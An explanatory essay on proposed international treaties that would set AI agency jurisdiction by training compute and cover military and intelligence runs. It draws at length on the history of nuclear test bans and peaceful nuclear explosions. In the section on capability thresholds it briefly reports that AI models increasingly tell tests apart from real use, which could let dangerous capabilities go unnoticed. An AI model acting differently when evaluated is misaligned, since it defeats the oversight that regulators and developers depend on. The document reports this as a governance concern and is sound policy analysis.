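# International jurisdiction over frontier AI training defined by compute, with military and intelligence programmes included

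## What it means to define an AI agency's reach by compute

Several proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would set up an agency with authority over the training of the most capable models, known as frontier models. Some define the agency's reach by a physical quantity, usually the amount of computation used in training, and treat a company's training and an army's the same way. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a draft of fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects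 catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task. Their text, the MIRI draft, is an example for negotiators to work from. No state has adopted it, and no treaty of this kind is in force.

### Training and how to count it

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and changes the parameters a little to shrink the error. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, this takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.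 Post-training is any later training, such as training the model further on X-ray images or rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics. Writing a better prompt is not training, and neither is inference, the everyday running of a finished model to get answers from it, because neither changes the parameters.

The chips are specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. One of them, the NVIDIA H100, performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits), and the MIRI draft measures other chips in H100-equivalents.

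Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance that a car has travelled. The speed of a chip or a data centre, in FLOP per second, is a separate quantity, and a treaty text that confuses the two will not work. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives a rule of thumb for large language models:

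C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter causes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

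6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is above the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit a run (10^24) and below the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" (10^25).

The Commission's second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach. By this formula, 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would finish the training in the example in about 15 days, while 16 would need about 25 years. The first method uses the model's design and the second uses the data centre's records, so an inspector who has both can check one against the other. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 percent. That tolerance is loose, but it is small compared with the gaps between the thresholds that governments and researchers have proposed, which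 mostly differ by factors of ten or more.

There is less agreement on which compute to include in the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes counting only pre-training, on the grounds that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute and that many different people may fine-tune the same model, which makes it impractical to measure again each time. For the largest models, the European Commission counts nearly all compute that adds to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate training data that is not public, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit for post-training. The case for leaving out post-training has weakened since 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from bigger pre-training runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from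 post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

### Three quantities that could trigger jurisdiction

A treaty can give the agency authority over an activity when a developer's training compute, someone's stock of chips, or a model's capability exceeds a set threshold. These facts become known at different times, which matters if the treaty is meant to prevent a model from being built.

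A developer can estimate the compute for a large training run before it starts, using the planned model design and dataset. Cloud companies already record chip-hours during the run to bill their customers, and an inspector can later check the developer's declared total against those records. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists both the early estimate and the later check among the main advantages of compute as a legal trigger.

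Compute also roughly tracks capability. As training compute rises, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly, while its practical abilities improve less regularly. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year, so a fixed compute threshold permits increasingly capable models over time.

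The number of chips someone holds can be known even earlier, before anyone has planned a training run, because chips are physical objects that have to be made, bought and installed. But the count doesn't show how the chips are used, since the same cluster can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Heim and Koessler note that Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, had one reporting rule for large training runs and another for computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever the owner did with them. An international agreement has the same choice of units, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*, and it can use both. The MIRI draft requires clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities. Someone who keeps to 16 chips outside those facilities would need the 25 years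 in the example above, so the limit on unmonitored chips makes the limit on operations harder to evade.

Capability is what people worry about, but it is the last of the three to become known. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training it. Abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Testing a finished model can reveal that a capability exists, but proving that one is absent is far harder, and later post-training may add it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous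 capability go unnoticed.

An agency can learn something about a model during training. The MIRI draft would let its agency, the Coalition Technical Body, demand checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and order a pause if they looked worrying. But if a treaty allows intervention only after a test result, most or all of the model will already exist by then. If merely running the model is dangerous, the agency has to control inference as well as training, which is much more intrusive.

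Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter, and that capability tests should determine what happens to the models it catches. That suits a national regulator who wants to know which companies to look at. The MIRI draft relies much more on compute, since exceeding its upper limit is itself a violation, but it still uses all three quantities. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it limits training runs, requires monitoring of chip clusters, and lets the agency test new models so that it can adjust the training limits.

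### Whose training counts

Whether a defence ministry has to obey the rule is a separate choice from which of these quantities to use. Under purpose-blind jurisdiction, authority depends on a measurable quantity, not on whether the activity's purpose is civilian or military. A purpose-based exemption removes an activity from a rule because the activity serves defence, intelligence or national security.

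Setting a compute threshold and deciding whom it covers are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse because a number looks neutral. The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold but exempts AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. A rule can also cover everyone without using a number. Article I of the MIRI draft forbids each party to develop superintelligence "by any means" and sets no figure for operations or chips. Article IV sets the compute limits, which bind the state itself and every entity in its jurisdiction.

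Even under this draft, a run's purpose sometimes matters. Article IV lets the agency authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Either leading member of the coalition can veto this permission, and a run authorised above the prohibited level stays under oversight. Under a defence exemption, by contrast, a state would in practice declare its own run to be military, and the agency would no longer be able to monitor it.

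A compute threshold is also easier to apply when it covers all training regardless of purpose than when it exempts some programmes. An inspector can count chips and operations without determining what the model is for. With an exemption, someone has to determine that, and the government claiming the exemption holds most of the evidence. The purpose can also change, since an army can start using a general model a month after a company trained it for office work.

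### The argument from loss of control

The main argument for covering everyone starts from loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report classes this as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Based on evidence from before December 2025, it judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose this danger but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

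Such an outcome can arise without anyone intending it, because training sets billions or trillions of parameters automatically rather than writing a developer's aims into the model line by line. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can examine the result well enough to say why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. If they are right, the danger comes from the training process and its scale. A defence ministry that runs the same process on the same chips as a company gets the same kind of model, with the same uncertainty about what it will do.

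Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, holds that the important risks fall on all of humanity, not only on the states that develop AI, and expects members of an agreement to press other states to join for that reason. Scher and colleagues write that "any actor building ASI [artificial superintelligence], anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone".

Together, these steps leave little room for a defence exemption. An exemption would free from oversight some of the few actors that can afford a very large run, without making the run any less dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that this may change as governments realise how advanced AI could affect the balance of power. An exemption would make those facilities lawful. It would also weaken the bargain for everyone else. Scher and colleagues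 estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and a government that halts its own companies while a rival's army continues faces much the same problem.

The same reasoning is also an argument against exempting trusted groups from a compute limit. If nobody knows how to keep control of a system above that size, the staff of an international project don't know either. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* records proposals for such an exemption, which would let a multinational consortium work above a limit that binds everyone else.

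A critic can answer that who trains a system matters, because some developers are more careful than others. Scher and colleagues reply that care is not yet enough to ensure safety, since nobody, regulators included, knows how to make a very advanced system reliably share human values. Experts differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A reader who trusts careful developers more than MIRI does will find the case for a complete ban weaker. But that trust does not seem to support a military exemption, because what mattered would then be the quality of the safeguards, which an agency could examine in an army's laboratory as well as in a company's.

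The argument applies only to the kind of harm it starts from. Where harm comes from deliberate use, purpose matters a great deal. A model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design program that normally avoids poisonous molecules. Researchers made the program dangerous by reversing that goal, and in less than six hours it found tens of thousands of highly toxic molecules. Specialised models like this can also need so little compute that a threshold for frontier training would not cover them, whoever ran them.

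States also disagree about whose use is harmful. Finke lists several risks that could lead a government to negotiate: autonomous AI, military AI and the failure of deterrence, misuse such as engineered pandemics, and unemployment. A government that mainly fears terrorists may trust its own army with a powerful model and want that army exempted, while one that mainly fears a rival's army will want the rule to cover that army first. Both could sign a text that applies regardless of purpose, and Scher and colleagues hope for support from people who do not share their worry about loss of control. But the disagreement would return when the parties had to decide when it is safe to relax the limits, because, as Finke points out, that decision requires them to agree on why they imposed the limits.

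### The order of a drafter's tasks

A drafter who wants the rules to apply whatever the purpose of the training must first defend that choice. The obvious precedent is the nuclear test ban, which covers civil as well as military explosions. The drafter must then word the scope so that no government can claim its armed forces are exempt because the text doesn't mention them. The text also needs thresholds before states can declare their chips and move the larger clusters into a limited number of facilities, military ones included. Inspectors then need ways to check training inside classified sites and to find undeclared ones. Even if all of this works, armed forces may secretly adapt models small enough to be lawful, and some states will refuse to open their military programmes at all. The articles of the MIRI draft follow a similar order, from definitions and training limits to chip clusters,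 the supply chain and checks on how the chips are used.

The order is not strict, because the thresholds depend on what inspectors can achieve later. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from going elsewhere, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips fails first, because a small facility is hard to tell from an ordinary building. A drafter may therefore have to set the thresholds twice, first based on the danger and then based on what a search can find.

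## Why the nuclear test ban covers peaceful explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) is the fullest precedent for a rule that covers an activity regardless of its purpose. Article I, which *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reprints, forbids each member state to set off "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The last four words cover peaceful nuclear explosions, which states set off for civil purposes such as digging a canal or releasing natural gas. Governments took more than thirty years to settle whether to allow them. Negotiators in 1963, 1976 and 1996 all faced the problem that a civil explosion can teach its makers much of what a weapon test would.

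### Explosions for digging and drilling

Both superpowers ran programmes of civil nuclear explosions. Under Project Plowshare, the United States set off 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973. One of them, Sedan, blew a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert in 1962, as a trial for excavating harbours and canals. Later explosions in New Mexico and Colorado cracked underground rock to release natural gas. The Soviet Union set off about 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988. Soviet engineers used them to map deep rock layers, raise the output of oil and gas fields, hollow out storage caverns, put out burning gas wells and, in one case, make a reservoir.

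Neither programme grew into an industry. The two governments gave them up amid worries about the environment and with few if any economic benefits, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the CTBT by a campaigner who reported on the negotiations from Geneva. The programmes were also a small part of nuclear testing. A United Nations paper counts some 2,000 test explosions between 1945 and May 1998, including 1,032 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union.

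### What the United States traded away in 1963

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to agree a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article II of the American and British draft made an exception for peaceful explosions. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted to remove both this exception and a clause that let a party withdraw. By 17 July, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, the exception was the only point in Article I on which the drafting committee still disagreed. Averell Harriman, who led the American team, told Gromyko that the withdrawal clause mattered more, because without it the Senate might refuse to approve the treaty. Harriman believed the United States could drop the exception if Gromyko accepted that clause.

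Harriman had planned the trade. Notes to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, a summary of the same day's talks, show that Washington had agreed to it on 16 July, on the understanding that a later amendment might permit peaceful explosions again. If the exception was dropped, Harriman was to make clear that the ban covered peaceful explosions. A second message suggested keeping part of the exception to win votes in Congress, but Harriman reported that this had already failed. On 18 July the Soviet side submitted its own withdrawal clause, and the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* shows that the negotiators were arguing over its wording.

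These talks produced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, whose first article includes the words "or any other nuclear explosion", as the copy in the National Archives shows. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* records the official explanation by George Ball, then acting Secretary of State, that a peaceful explosion would be hard to tell from a weapon test without extra controls. *ARTICLE I*, an American commentary on the 1996 treaty republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces the phrase to the same worry. It says the negotiators of 1963 recognised that any nuclear explosion could bring military benefits, so a state might run useful weapon tests and call them civil.

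The telegrams show that bargaining also shaped the decision. Washington knew the argument about military benefits but still asked for an exception, then dropped it in exchange for a clause it wanted more. This suggests that argument alone may not be enough to close an exemption. The United States also gave up less than it might seem, because underground explosions remained lawful as long as no radioactive debris crossed the border. Most of Plowshare and the whole Soviet programme came later.

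### Article V and India's test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) restricted the spread of nuclear explosive devices but allowed peaceful explosions. Article I, which Scher and colleagues quote as a model for their own first article, forbids the nuclear powers to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire either. In return, Article V gave them a share, without discrimination, in any benefits of peaceful explosions. A nuclear power would bring and detonate the device, so another state could have a canal dug, for example, without ever owning the explosive.

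India stayed outside the NPT. In 1974 it announced that it had exploded a nuclear device underground for peaceful purposes, and in May 1998 it announced five underground test explosions, which it did not describe as peaceful. The 1974 explosion did not violate the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which India had joined, because it took place underground. India could also call it peaceful without having to prove it, because no other government had a right to examine the device or the data its scientists collected. Johnson writes that, with India's example in mind, few states negotiating the CTBT two decades later wanted to risk a clause that could legitimise weapons research under a civil name.

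### One limit for both kinds of explosion

Less than two months after the Indian test, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The cap applied at the weapon test sites each side had named, so a government that wanted data on a larger warhead could set it off elsewhere and describe the explosion as civil engineering.

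Article III of the treaty therefore called for a separate agreement on peaceful explosions. The negotiations began in Moscow in October 1974 and took six sessions over 18 months, according to the State Department's *PNE Treaty*. Meanwhile, the White House did not ask the Senate to approve the first treaty. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains that this was because the first treaty would have been incomplete without the second.

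American and Soviet negotiators looked for a way to allow civil explosions above 150 kilotons without yielding the weapons benefits that the 1974 treaty denied. *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, an American briefing for allied governments, reports that the two sides put considerable effort into the problem but did not find a solution. The companion treaty, which they signed on 28 May 1976, therefore set the same cap of 150 kilotons. This failure is better evidence than a statement of principle, since the Soviet Union had a working civil programme and good reason to want a different answer.

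The two treaties also classified explosions by location, so no one had to establish intentions. An explosion at a named weapon test site counted as a weapon test, and an underground explosion anywhere else counted as peaceful and came under the 1976 rules. A supplementary statement said that developing a new explosive was not a "peaceful application", but it also barred test facilities and test instruments from civil explosions, and an observer can look for those.

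Engineers sometimes wanted to fire several charges together, for instance along the line of a canal. Distant seismometers cannot always separate such charges, so one oversized explosion might hide among them. The treaty allowed these groups a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, with no single charge above 150. The rights of the other side grew with the planned yield:

| Planned yield | Observation under the 1976 treaty |
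|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | No observers. The other side relied on national technical means and on data from the state carrying out the explosion |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Observers if both governments agreed on the need for them, mainly to confirm the local geology |
| Group above 150 kilotons | Observers by right, who measured the yield of each charge on site |
| Group of 500 to 1,500 kilotons | The same, plus a local network of seismometers to detect any undeclared explosion |

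The observers measured a charge by placing electrical equipment near it to record how fast the shock wave travelled through the rock. The briefing calls their presence a breakthrough, because the Soviet Union had never before agreed to on-site observation on its territory. The state carrying out a civil explosion, however small, also had to declare its purpose, place, date, planned yield, depth and geology. The declared purpose helped the other side judge whether the project made sense, but it did not raise the cap.

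Both treaties entered into force only in December 1990, with a new protocol that tightened the checks. It required at least 180 days' notice before either side placed a charge above 35 kilotons. It also barred explosions above that size in cavities of more than 20,000 cubic metres unless the two governments agreed on how to verify them, presumably because a large cavity muffles the shock. Neither side could leave the civil treaty while the weapons treaty remained in force, so neither could escape the limits on civil explosions by giving up only one treaty.

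### How China's demand ended up in Article VIII

When the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, began work on the CTBT in 1994, almost every delegation wanted to ban peaceful explosions along with the rest. Some had additional reasons; according to a United Nations record, Austria cited the environment and health. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, disagreed. He argued that arms control should not hold back peaceful science, and that a populous developing country with little energy and few minerals per head could not permanently renounce a promising technology. China proposed that only the recognised nuclear-weapon states should carry out such explosions, under strict international monitoring.

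India then made the proposal awkward for China with an amendment that would have extended the privilege to any party that had already conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion, which meant India. Pakistan, usually close to China, opposed any clause allowing peaceful explosions, arguing that they contribute to proliferation.

Russia and Iran each offered a compromise in February 1996. Russia informally suggested a moratorium on civil explosions until someone could conduct one with no military benefit. Iran's draft treaty would have let the conference of member states approve an individual explosion in exceptional circumstances, by a four-fifths majority and with verification. Several opponents of peaceful explosions became more receptive to Iran's draft because they assumed that nobody would ever meet its condition.

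Arms control groups persuaded them otherwise, according to Johnson, who evidently approves. A state could not support its request for an explosion without laboratory research, so the clause implied a right to do that research. The treaty was supposed to treat its members equally, but either all of them would gain this right, which would contradict the NPT, or only the nuclear powers would have it. Even if no one ever used the exception, its condition that there be no military benefit would also give weapons laboratories a respectable reason to set up design teams and try to meet it. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico led the turn against both compromises.

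China softened its position in stages. It first asked the other nuclear powers for a separate article that would permit peaceful explosions if the member states agreed by consensus. On 6 June it said it could accept a temporary ban, and on 18 June it proposed that every review conference consider the matter. Canada, which had always opposed peaceful explosions, then worked with China on a version that moved the subject from the basic obligations to Article VIII, which covers reviews of the treaty. The chair of the negotiations, Jaap Ramaker, included this version in the draft of 28 June.

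The treaty leaves one long route to permitting peaceful explosions. A party must first ask a review conference to consider them. The conference must decide by consensus that the treaty may permit them, and must then recommend an amendment that rules out any military benefit. The amendment needs a second consensus, at an amendment conference, and then ratification. Any single party can therefore block the change at either conference. According to the American commentary in FAS's *ARTICLE VIII*, the United States knows of no way to rule out military benefits and does not foresee one. The first review conference is not due until ten years after the treaty enters into force, which has not yet happened. Still, the wording allowed China to maintain that peaceful explosions remained possible, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the route in its summary of the treaty.

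Article I itself has no exception. The state must not carry out nuclear explosions, must prohibit and prevent them by anyone else in any place under its jurisdiction or control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere. According to the American commentary, a government may not give a company the money and technology to carry out an explosion on its behalf.

### The treaty in late 2026 and the dispute over zero yield

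The CTBT is still not in force after thirty years. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to the CTBTO's own release, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not. Johnson blames this list, which gave India a veto after India had announced that it would not join. The ban on civil explosions did not contribute to the delay.

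The treaty's supporters point out in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no state openly violates it and that its monitoring network already operates provisionally. But restraint on testing has become less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

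These accusations concern very small explosions. Early in the negotiations, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia wanted to keep the right to low-yield tests, according to the Acronym Institute. China feared it lacked the technology for such tests and asked for a ban on any test that "releases nuclear energy". In August 1995 President Clinton backed "zero yield", a ban with no lower limit, and Russia formally accepted it in May 1996. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Americans had decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The Arms Control Association reports that the five nuclear powers in the NPT all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

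So the present dispute is mostly about what happened. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very low-yield nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. Data from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive. At such low yields, remote sensors may be unable to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake, and the treaty's short-notice inspections are not available until it enters into force. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" explosion, in which the device is fired in a space large enough to weaken the seismic signal (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

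Nobody in this dispute argues that an explosion at Lop Nur would have been lawful if it had served a civil purpose, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions whatever their purpose. That wording can't settle whether an explosion took place.

### Why nobody could verify the purpose

An exception for civil explosions would allow a state to gain weapons knowledge without breaking the law. A nuclear explosive that digs a harbour relies on the same technology as one that destroys a city, so firing either one shows its designers whether their calculations were right.

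Adding conditions to the permission does not close this gap. Observers can measure the yield, depth and position of a charge, but they cannot tell from these what the designers learned. To find out, they would need to examine the device and its test data, which would reveal weapon secrets to a rival. In the mid-1960s, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson of the State Department could not see how to get assurances about peaceful explosions without revealing the technology of American devices. Checking compliance with a rule that covers explosions whatever their purpose requires much less of this secret information.

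Much of this also applies to AI training. A general model that a defence ministry trains to draft reports may also be able to plan operations or write code for cyberattacks. To confirm that a training run served national defence, inspectors would have to see the data, the tests and the intended uses, all of which the ministry would classify. The second article of the draft by Scher and colleagues avoids having to establish purpose by presuming that unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The treaties of the 1970s did something similar by sorting explosions by location.

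The argument is weaker for some models than for others because training data, unlike a seismic signal, can reveal a purpose. A system trained only on sonar recordings is probably for finding submarines, and an inspector with access to the data might reasonably believe a navy that said so. But developers train frontier models on very broad collections of text and images, so the purpose is hardest to determine for the largest training runs, which are the ones a compute limit is meant to cover.

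### Where the comparison with AI is weaker

The test ban extended a military rule to civil explosions, whereas an AI agreement that applies regardless of purpose would have to prevent states from exempting their military programmes. The technical argument is the same in both cases, since an explosive or a model does not change with its civil or military label. Preventing a military exemption looks much harder politically. By 1996 the two countries with large civil explosion programmes had dropped them, and China settled for a route to permission that it will probably never use. Defence ministries, however, expect a great deal from AI, and they control the secrecy rules that would keep inspectors out.

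The CTBT's ban on weapon tests may therefore be the more relevant precedent. Five nuclear powers signed it, which shows that armed forces can accept a limit on a physical activity. But they signed after some 2,000 explosions. France carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996 so that its laboratories could later work without them, and only then closed its test sites. Armed forces that had to stop large training runs now would have no comparable body of completed work to rely on.

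The treaty also lets the nuclear powers continue nearly all their other nuclear weapons work. According to the American commentary that FAS republished, states may still design, develop and produce nuclear weapons, model explosions on computers and run subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a chain reaction. They may also prepare for a test, because the negotiators thought a ban on preparations would be too hard to define and too costly to verify. The commentary also says that the treaty does not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.

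A limit on AI training would take more away from armed forces than a nuclear test ban does. A nuclear test checks a weapon that already exists, whereas a training run creates the model, so an army that can't train above the limit doesn't get the larger system. It could keep its existing models and train smaller ones, which might make the limit easier to accept, as continued laboratory work made the test ban easier for the weapons establishments to accept. India objected to that concession in the CTBT because it let the nuclear powers go on refining their arsenals, and it demanded a timetable for disarmament. The complaint was accurate, though many negotiators took it as a pretext for refusing to join. States without frontier AI could make the same complaint about an agreement that let the leading military powers keep their present models and improve how they use them.

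The comparison is also weak on detection. An explosion sends shock waves through the earth, and in 2006, 20 monitoring stations around the world picked up North Korea's low-yield test even though the network was only 60 percent complete. A training run gives distant sensors no comparable signal, so finding an undeclared data centre is a separate and harder problem. The CTBT's trouble with very small explosions suggests that when a legal limit lies below what instruments can reliably detect, governments make accusations that the data can neither confirm nor refute.

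The treaties of 1974 and 1976 are the closer model for a drafter who has to set a numerical limit. Like a compute limit, they allowed activity up to a fixed quantity and required more observation as the quantity grew. Their rule on groups of charges also addressed a problem that AI agreements will face, since a developer could split one large training run into several smaller ones. The nuclear cap was more stable in one respect, because 150 kilotons is the same amount of energy in any year, while better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations.

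The MIRI draft permits larger runs in fields such as medical technology. This is closer to Iran's proposed clause than to the CTBT's final text, because approval would not require an amendment. The 1996 objection to Iran's clause also applies here. Developers, including military ones, would have a reason to design very large projects that look medical enough to qualify.

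## How to word the scope so that military and intelligence runs are covered

A drafter can bring armed forces under a compute limit by naming them or by using words general enough to include them. The published drafts use both approaches, not always consistently. The choice matters most after signature, when a government may argue that nobody meant the limit to apply to its defence programme. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how the text says who must refrain, from what, and where.

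### The operative words of the published drafts

Article II of Miotti's treaty commits each state "to prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above an upper threshold. The September 2025 revision keeps those words. Another paragraph of the same article bans human-level AI and superintelligence "for civilian or military purposes", however little compute they need. A government that signed the treaty could hardly claim later that its army was outside the ban.

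Naming the military in one clause can weaken the clauses that leave it out. Between the treaty's lower and upper thresholds, states must regulate "any entity" that develops or uses a system, but this provision omits the words "civilian or military", which the treaty uses elsewhere. A defence ministry's lawyer could argue that the drafters mentioned the military when they meant to include it, so these regulations do not apply to the armed forces. The article on communicating dangers supports that argument, because it obliges only "civilian" developers to share evidence of dangerous AI development.

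The verb "prohibit" is also a problem, because a state that undertakes to prohibit something promises to make and enforce a rule, which is not quite a promise to refrain from the activity itself. The summary printed before the treaty uses clearer wording, in which states agree "not to develop" systems above the threshold.

Article IV of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, contains both promises: each party agrees not to conduct training runs above the limits and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Articles I, II and IV do not mention armed forces or intelligence services. For the basic case they don't have to, because under international law the official conduct of a ministry, an army or a spy agency counts as the conduct of the state. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out this rule in its 2001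 articles on state responsibility. The MIRI draft's reporting duty also covers both the party's own runs and those of entities in its jurisdiction, so it avoids the gap in Miotti's middle range.

Under Article II of the MIRI draft, the parties must also assume that an unauthorised run is an attempt to create superintelligence, which would violate the central promise in Article I. Suppose an air force secretly trains a model above the strict threshold and, once discovered, explains that the model schedules aircraft maintenance. The run violates Article IV whatever the model is for, and because the agency did not authorise it, the parties must presume that it violates Article I as well. The draft leaves open whether the air force may rebut this presumption. If it may, the parties will again have to argue about purpose, using evidence that only the air force holds. Adding a sentence that rules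 out any defence based on purpose would prevent this.

The two drafts also differ in the activities they ban. Miotti's ban extends to possession and use, so an army could not lawfully run a large model it had stolen or bought from a non-member. Article IV of the MIRI draft covers only training, and Article I covers deployment only of superintelligence. But the wider ban is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, where both drafts' prohibitions start. Many of these models are public, and Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using them. A drafter could get most of the wider ban's benefit by banning transfer and use only for models trained after the treaty takes effect.

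*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, and states would pause development if the institutes found the risks unacceptable. The treaty "would ideally apply" to public and private developers and to civilian and military models. This is a recommendation rather than treaty text, and "ideally" suggests that negotiators may give up military coverage or other parts of this scope.

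Limits on audits also make this broad scope less valuable than it seems. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run tests that need deep access and security clearance only on models from its own jurisdiction. An army would then submit its model to its own government's institute, and the other members would have to accept the result. Governments might agree to this more readily, but it would give their rivals little assurance.

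If the scope clause includes the state, the enforcement clauses must also apply to it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Two of them, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, prohibit training above a fixed level. According to this comparison, Aguirre would require developers to hold licences and get an authority's approval before training, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would have computing providers check their customers. Customer checks would miss an intelligence service that owns its data centre, and a government that issues licences could license its own programmes. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose inspectors and licences built into the chips, which could work at such a site if the state had to accept them.

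### Whether general words survive a security claim

A party to an agreement like the MIRI draft might run a secret military programme. If another party found it, the first could argue that every state keeps an implied right to protect its own security.

The legal case for this reply is weak. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must read a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. "Each Party" ordinarily includes the party's armed forces, and a ban on building superintelligence makes little sense if armies may build it. Nor can a state cite its domestic law, which would include its secrecy law, to justify a breach. Negotiators who want a security exception also usually write one. For example, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding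 international treaty on AI, expressly excludes national defence.

A government that wants its military runs exempt can also use the last example, citing the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act as evidence that states expect AI rules to exclude defence. It can argue that drafters who wanted to break with this practice would have said so. An impartial court would probably still read general words as covering military runs, but a dispute between military powers may never reach one. The outcome would then depend on how other governments, legislators and officials read the text, and mentioning the military explicitly leaves them less to argue about.

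The MIRI draft doesn't name the military, but two passages suggest that military sites are covered. Under Article VII, the agency adapts its checks to a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security", which would have little point if such sites were exempt. In the commentary on Article IV, the drafters also expect some training data to be classified. But the commentary is only the drafters' explanation, and negotiators could delete the Article VII provision without noticing that it helps show military sites are covered.

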